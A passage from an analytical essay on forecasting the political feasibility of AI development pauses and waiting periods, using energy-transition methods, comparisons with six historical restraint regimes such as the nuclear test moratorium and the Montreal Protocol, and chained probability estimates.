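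A result like this shows how unusual the effort would have to be, but not that it would fail. *Multi-level emission impacts of electrification and coal pathways in China's netzero transition* (2023) uses historical rates in the same way and warns that other countries' rates may be too conservative a guide to China.

Forecasters can test an outside view by using only data from before a past date to predict what happened after it. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues gave their model data up to 2015 and had it forecast 2023. It predicted that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity, and the actual share was 7%. The international pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030 falls near the 95th percentile of the model's projections, which implies roughly a one-in-twenty chance of meeting it. An assessor of AI rules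 could run a similar test by forecasting the effect of California's SB 53 using only what was public before it passed.

### Putting a number on a constraint

A single comparison is sometimes more useful than a map, as in Jenkins's (2014) carbon-price study, which Jewell and Cherp treat as a model. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing*, Jenkins explains how he estimated the price households would tolerate.

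Surveys suggested that American households would pay $80 to $200 a year to combat climate change. An average household causes about 34 tons of emissions a year, with state averages from 25 to 48, so households would tolerate a carbon price of roughly $2 to $8 a ton. Estimates of the damage from emissions ran from $15 to $150 a ton. Jenkins concluded that the tolerable price was anywhere from 60% below the damage to about a hundredth of it. The hundredfold gap that Jewell and Cherp cite is therefore the top of a wide range, but even with the smallest gap, a politically acceptable carbon price would be well below the damage.

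The method works because both numbers are in dollars per ton. For AI, an assessor could compare the delay that developers tolerate with the delay that a rule is meant to achieve. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait, which by Lifland's estimate would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it were a general rule. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to gain a year or two, which is 26 to 52 times as much. But Anthropic accepted the 14 days while its rivals did not have to wait, and Amodei supports a 60- to 90-day wait for everyone. That would cause about two months of delay, so his goal would be 6 to 12 times as much. This crude comparison suggests that a law that applied equally to all developers could get them to accept much more delay than they accept alone, but still much less than Amodei wants.

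### Six past attempts at restraint

A feasibility space for AI pauses can include far fewer cases. The table covers six attempts to make scientists, companies or governments hold back from something they wanted to do.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Commercial value given up | Detecting a breach | Substitute | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | None | Easy above ground, harder below | None for testing new designs | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
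| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Biologists in a new field | Little at the time | Hard, though few labs had the technique | Few for the experiments concerned | About seven months | Held until safety rules replaced it |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The same three governments, later many more | None | Easy, because of fallout | Underground tests | Still in force | The three complied but kept testing underground; France and China stayed out |
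| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Dozens of governments, later most | Almost none | Hard, with no inspections | Other weapons | Still in force | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, 1987 | About two dozen governments at first, later all | Moderate | Fairly easy, from trade records and air samples | New chemicals | Still in force | Production of the main chemicals almost ended |
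| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Researchers with US government money | Almost none | Fairly easy for the funder | Other experiments, in some cases | Just over three years | Largely held until a review system replaced it |

People who want an AI pause often cite the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. That conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, replaced the halt with the principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

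The biologists' motive may resemble the one behind AI companies' calls for a slower pace. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg, who led the effort, recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They also acted before there was much money to lose. James Watson supported the moratorium but came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. By the early 1980s, he and a co-author were describing a worldwide boom industry based on DNA. A moratorium then, with more money at stake, would have been a much better precedent for AI.

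The gain-of-function pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that it applied to all US government agencies and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the government lifted the pause in December 2017. The government could enforce the pause through its control of research funding, but it doesn't have that control over frontier AI developers because they raise their own money.

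### Placing AI rules on the map

Most of these outcomes seem to depend on whether outsiders could detect a breach and whether the participants could get most of what they wanted another way.

| | Breach fairly easy to detect | Breach hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the benefit available another way | Test ban treaty (held); Montreal Protocol (held); gain-of-function pause (largely held) | Biological Weapons Convention (the Soviet Union broke it) |
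| Little of the benefit available another way | Test moratorium (collapsed) | Recombinant DNA moratorium (held for about seven months) |

The two nuclear cases come closest to an experiment because they involve the same three governments. The Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing in 1961, so better detection would not have saved the moratorium. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so the governments could keep testing, and all three complied. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders between the moratorium's collapse and the treaty, which could also explain why the treaty held.

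The substitute can differ from what the rule forbids. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) argues that in virus research, quite different experiments can serve the same values as the dangerous ones. Under a waiting period for a new AI model, developers can still use the previous model for research and sell access to the new one, so a 60-day wait belongs in the top row. Nobody outside a company can yet check how it uses its models internally, so the rule starts in the right-hand column, beside the Biological Weapons Convention. Letting auditors read the logs of what runs on a developer's chips would move it to the left.

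A year-long halt to all improvement of frontier models belongs in the bottom row. With today's weak verification, the only comparable past case is a moratorium that lasted seven months and cost very little money. With better verification, the closest case would be the test moratorium, which isn't much more encouraging.

### How much six cases can support

All three cases in the top left of the map held or largely held. If such rules held only half the time, all three would still hold one time in eight.

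The choice of cases could also bias the comparison. People remember restraints that worked well or collapsed dramatically more readily than ones that faded away. Proposals that nobody adopted are also missing from the comparison. In March 2023, for example, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the leading developers carried on. An assessor needs such cases to forecast whether anyone will adopt a pause, but not to forecast what a pause would do once it was law.

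Someone who knows that a rule held may also conclude too readily that its substitutes were good. One remedy is to rate each case using only documents written before the outcome was known.

People can also disagree about what it means for a rule to have held. The 1963 test ban treaty ended most fallout from American, Soviet and British tests. But the US and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, so it did little to slow weapons development. A compute threshold could have a similar record if developers moved their work below it.

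AI differs from all six cases in how much money is involved. The chemical companies that gave up ozone-damaging products earned only a small part of their income from them and could sell the replacements. None of the six rules involved a company holding back the product that earns nearly all its revenue. AI may also change more during a seven-month pause than genetics did in 1974. But there are only a few frontier developers, they depend on chips that are hard to make, and several of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. On balance, the cases probably make a long pause look easier than it would be.

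### Combining the evidence into a verdict

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would impose a 60-day waiting period on all US frontier developers from January 2028, but auditors could not see developers' logs until 2029. The assessor counts the rule as a success if, throughout 2028, every developer keeps each new frontier model out of AI research for at least 50 of the 60 days. Because the audience is Congress, the forecast assumes the bill passes. The ranges below are rough guesses, and each assumes the earlier links hold.

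| Link | Chance | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The legal definition covers the models that developers use for research | 50–80% | Comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait |
| Officials can find out whether a developer is using a waiting model | 30–60% | Auditors who can read the logs from the first day |
| Developers expect a breach to cost more than it gains | 50–80% | Daily fines tied to revenue, and fast injunctions |
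| Developers can't get most of the same help from another model | 50–75% | Applying the wait to rivals' models and to distilled copies |

Multiplying the probabilities of the links, as with the chain of approvals for the FRONTIER Act, gives an overall probability of 4% to 29%, or 12% using the midpoint of each range. Detection, the second link, is the weakest. If auditors had access from the first day and that raised the probability of detection to 70–90%, the overall range would be 9% to 43%, and the midpoints would give 21%.

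This calculation leaves out developers that would obey even if nobody could catch them, as the biologists apparently did in 1974. The reference cases help correct for that. A breach was hard to detect in two of them, and the rule held in one of those two, so the outside view starts at about 50%. Neither rule cost anyone much money, which is a good reason to cut the figure to perhaps 25%. A fair verdict between that and the 12% from the chain is about 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

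If auditors are in place from the first day, we can compare the rule with the four past cases in which a breach was easier to detect. Three of the four held, so the estimate starts at 75% and falls to perhaps 45% after allowing for the money. Combining that with the 21% from the chain gives about a third. Another assessor could defend different adjustments, but writing them down lets a reader see where the two assessors disagree.

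The verdict should also allow for partial success. If there is a 20% chance that developers wait the full 60 days, a 50% chance that they wait 20 days and a 30% chance that they don't wait at all, the expected wait is 22 days.

An assessor should decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Inspectors could plant forbidden jobs in a developer's data centre to test the auditors, and if the auditors caught nine out of ten, the probability of the second link would rise to about 90%. The third should fall sharply if officials ignored the first public accusation of a breach. The fourth should fall if researchers worked about as fast with a small distilled model as with the large one that was waiting. An assessor could also learn from whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day promise after a rival releases a stronger model.

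### The trouble with traffic lights

Many assessments score a proposal green, amber or red on a list of criteria and then combine the scores. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done this in its reports with six categories of obstacle, from economic to ecological. The result is easy to read, but Jewell and Cherp see two problems with it.

Scores for different proposals may not mean the same thing. In one assessment, for example, public acceptance was treated as a barrier for electric vehicles but not for solar power. That is hard to justify unless somebody has measured acceptance of both in the same way.

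The other question is how to weight the scores. In this invented example, a green link has a 90% chance of holding, an amber link 60% and a red link 5%.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Green | Amber |
| Detection | Red | Amber |
| Penalties | Green | Amber |
| No easy workaround | Green | Amber |
| Average score (green 2, amber 1, red 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chance that all four links hold | 4% | 13% |

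Rule A has the better average, although Rule B is over three times as likely to work. The two rules tie if detection counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, and Rule B wins if it counts four times as much, so the ranking depends on the chosen weight. No average works well here, because good penalties can't make up for being unable to detect a breach. Traffic-light ratings are still a reasonable initial check that an assessor hasn't forgotten a whole category of problem.

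### How assessments go wrong

Opponents can change their minds, so an assessor shouldn't treat their opposition as permanent. DuPont, then the largest maker of ozone-damaging chemicals, resisted controls for years before supporting international limits in 1986. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and later asked California to strengthen it. Jewell, in *Political Feasibility of Energy Transitions*, criticises treating political factors as static barriers and proposes a map that changes as actors and conditions do. Drafters can also reduce opposition themselves. Jenkins and Karplus modelled carbon prices under political limits and found that well-placed subsidies or payments could relieve those limits. A drafter of an AI rule could similarly offer government contracts to developers that accept early audits.

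Assessors can also easily overestimate the power of the people who commissioned the assessment. Jewell and Cherp describe how climate researchers who work closely with policymakers may hesitate to ask whether those policymakers really control what a plan depends on. Anyone who advises a bill's sponsors has the same incentive not to ask. A simple check is to write beside each link in the chain who decides it.

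Adoption of a rule is a poor measure of its effect. Most of the world's governments have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and for years the Soviet Union was both a member and its worst violator. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that states organised that treaty, while individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting a month before the treaty took effect. The scientists' moratorium had no legal force, yet they seem to have kept to it. Even careful researchers can mix promises with results. Vinichenko and colleagues, for example, included pledges to give up coal in their count of 147 cases.

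Finally, forecasting a low probability of success can discourage people from trying something worthwhile. If a rule would cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm when it works, a 20% chance of success justifies it. Calling the rule infeasible would hide that it is worth trying, and could persuade supporters to give up, making the forecast come true. Jewell and Cherp would mark the area without precedents as one that needs unprecedented effort, and leave policymakers free to attempt it.

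An assessor who judges a rule infeasible should state which version of the rule the verdict covers and for what period. In September 1961, after the moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed, an assessor could easily have judged any test ban infeasible. Less than two years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one, after negotiators had left out underground tests.
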